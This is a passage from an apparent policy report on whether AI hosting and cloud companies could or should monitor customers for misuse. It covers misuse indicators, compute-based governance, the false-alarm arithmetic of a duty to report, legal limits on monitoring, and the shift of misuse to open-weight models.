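*Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete, Cobbe and colleagues, 2020) examines how a company that sells AI over the internet could detect misuse by its customers. It suggests looking for patterns of use that warrant investigation. For example, a customer who sends a face-recognition service huge numbers of different faces might be running mass surveillance. *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse* (Javadi, Norval, Cloete and Singh, 2021) develops these "misuse indicators" into a classification and tests some examples.

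This approach lets the host store less of the customer's data, because some indicators need only counts. It would suit a case like the Israeli military's use of Azure, where the amount of activity was unusual but each request might have looked harmless. It would help much less in the Lyon case, because one man asking a few questions a day does not noticeably change any count, so someone has to examine what he wrote.

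The researchers wanted an indicator to lead to an investigation, not an automatic penalty. They also raised legal difficulties with monitoring, including data protection. They examined what companies could do, and a legislature would still have to decide what to require.

Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) went further in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They proposed that governments regulate AI partly through the companies that supply the computing power, and gave those companies four roles:

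- protecting AI models and the data centres that run them from theft and attack;
- keeping records that governments can use to see who is developing advanced AI;
- verifying what customers are doing;
- enforcing the rules, for example by cutting off a customer who breaks them.

There is a good practical case for this because few companies can supply enough chips to train the largest models, and those companies already know who their biggest customers are and how much computing power each uses. A cloud company can often recognise a huge training run from that information without opening the customer's files.

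The use of a finished model is much harder to police with the records that would reveal a training run. The Lyon plan needs very little computing power, and those records would look the same whether the man asked about bacteria or train times. To verify and enforce against this kind of misuse, a host would have to examine text, which the proposal is meant to avoid for training runs.

### Objections to a duty on hosts

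A duty to report would send many innocent people's conversations to the authorities unless someone checked them first. In the earlier invented example, a platform flagged 1,018 requests a day, of which 18 were dangerous. If the law made the host report every flag:

- Reports in a year: 1,018 × 365, or about 372,000.
- Reports that concerned a dangerous request: 18 × 365, or 6,570.

Amazon's actual record with training data was worse, with one correct report in 250 instead of one in 57. Those false alarms pointed to public web pages, but false alarms about biology would point to people like the pharmacist, whom the police might then contact.

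The law could limit the duty to cases that a human reviewer has confirmed, as in Lyon. That would remove most false alarms, and police would receive reports with an account and a conversation attached. But reviewers would have to read more of customers' text, which the banks and law firms objected to when Anthropic introduced its storage rule.

Such a duty would also give hosts a reason not to review conversations, because what they learned would expose them to legal risk. They could avoid that risk by storing nothing. Section 2258A has the same weakness, but abuse images are easier to detect when someone sends them. NCMEC shares digital fingerprints of more than 12 million known images and videos with the 78 companies that have asked for them. No comparable list could identify a new plan for an attack, and the signs may appear only when someone compares conversations from several days.

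Lawmakers could try to close this gap by requiring hosts to search for misuse. In the United States, that would raise the constitutional problem that Congress avoided in section 2258A. The Digital Services Act bars EU countries from imposing a general monitoring duty on the services it covers. A narrower law could require storage and automated checks only for the most capable models, as Anthropic already requires by contract. A court might still treat this as a search on the government's behalf.

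Some misuse would also move to open-weight models such as Qwen and Kimi, which people can run on rented servers where no host checks their prompts. The cloud company would know who was paying for the servers but would not normally see the prompts.
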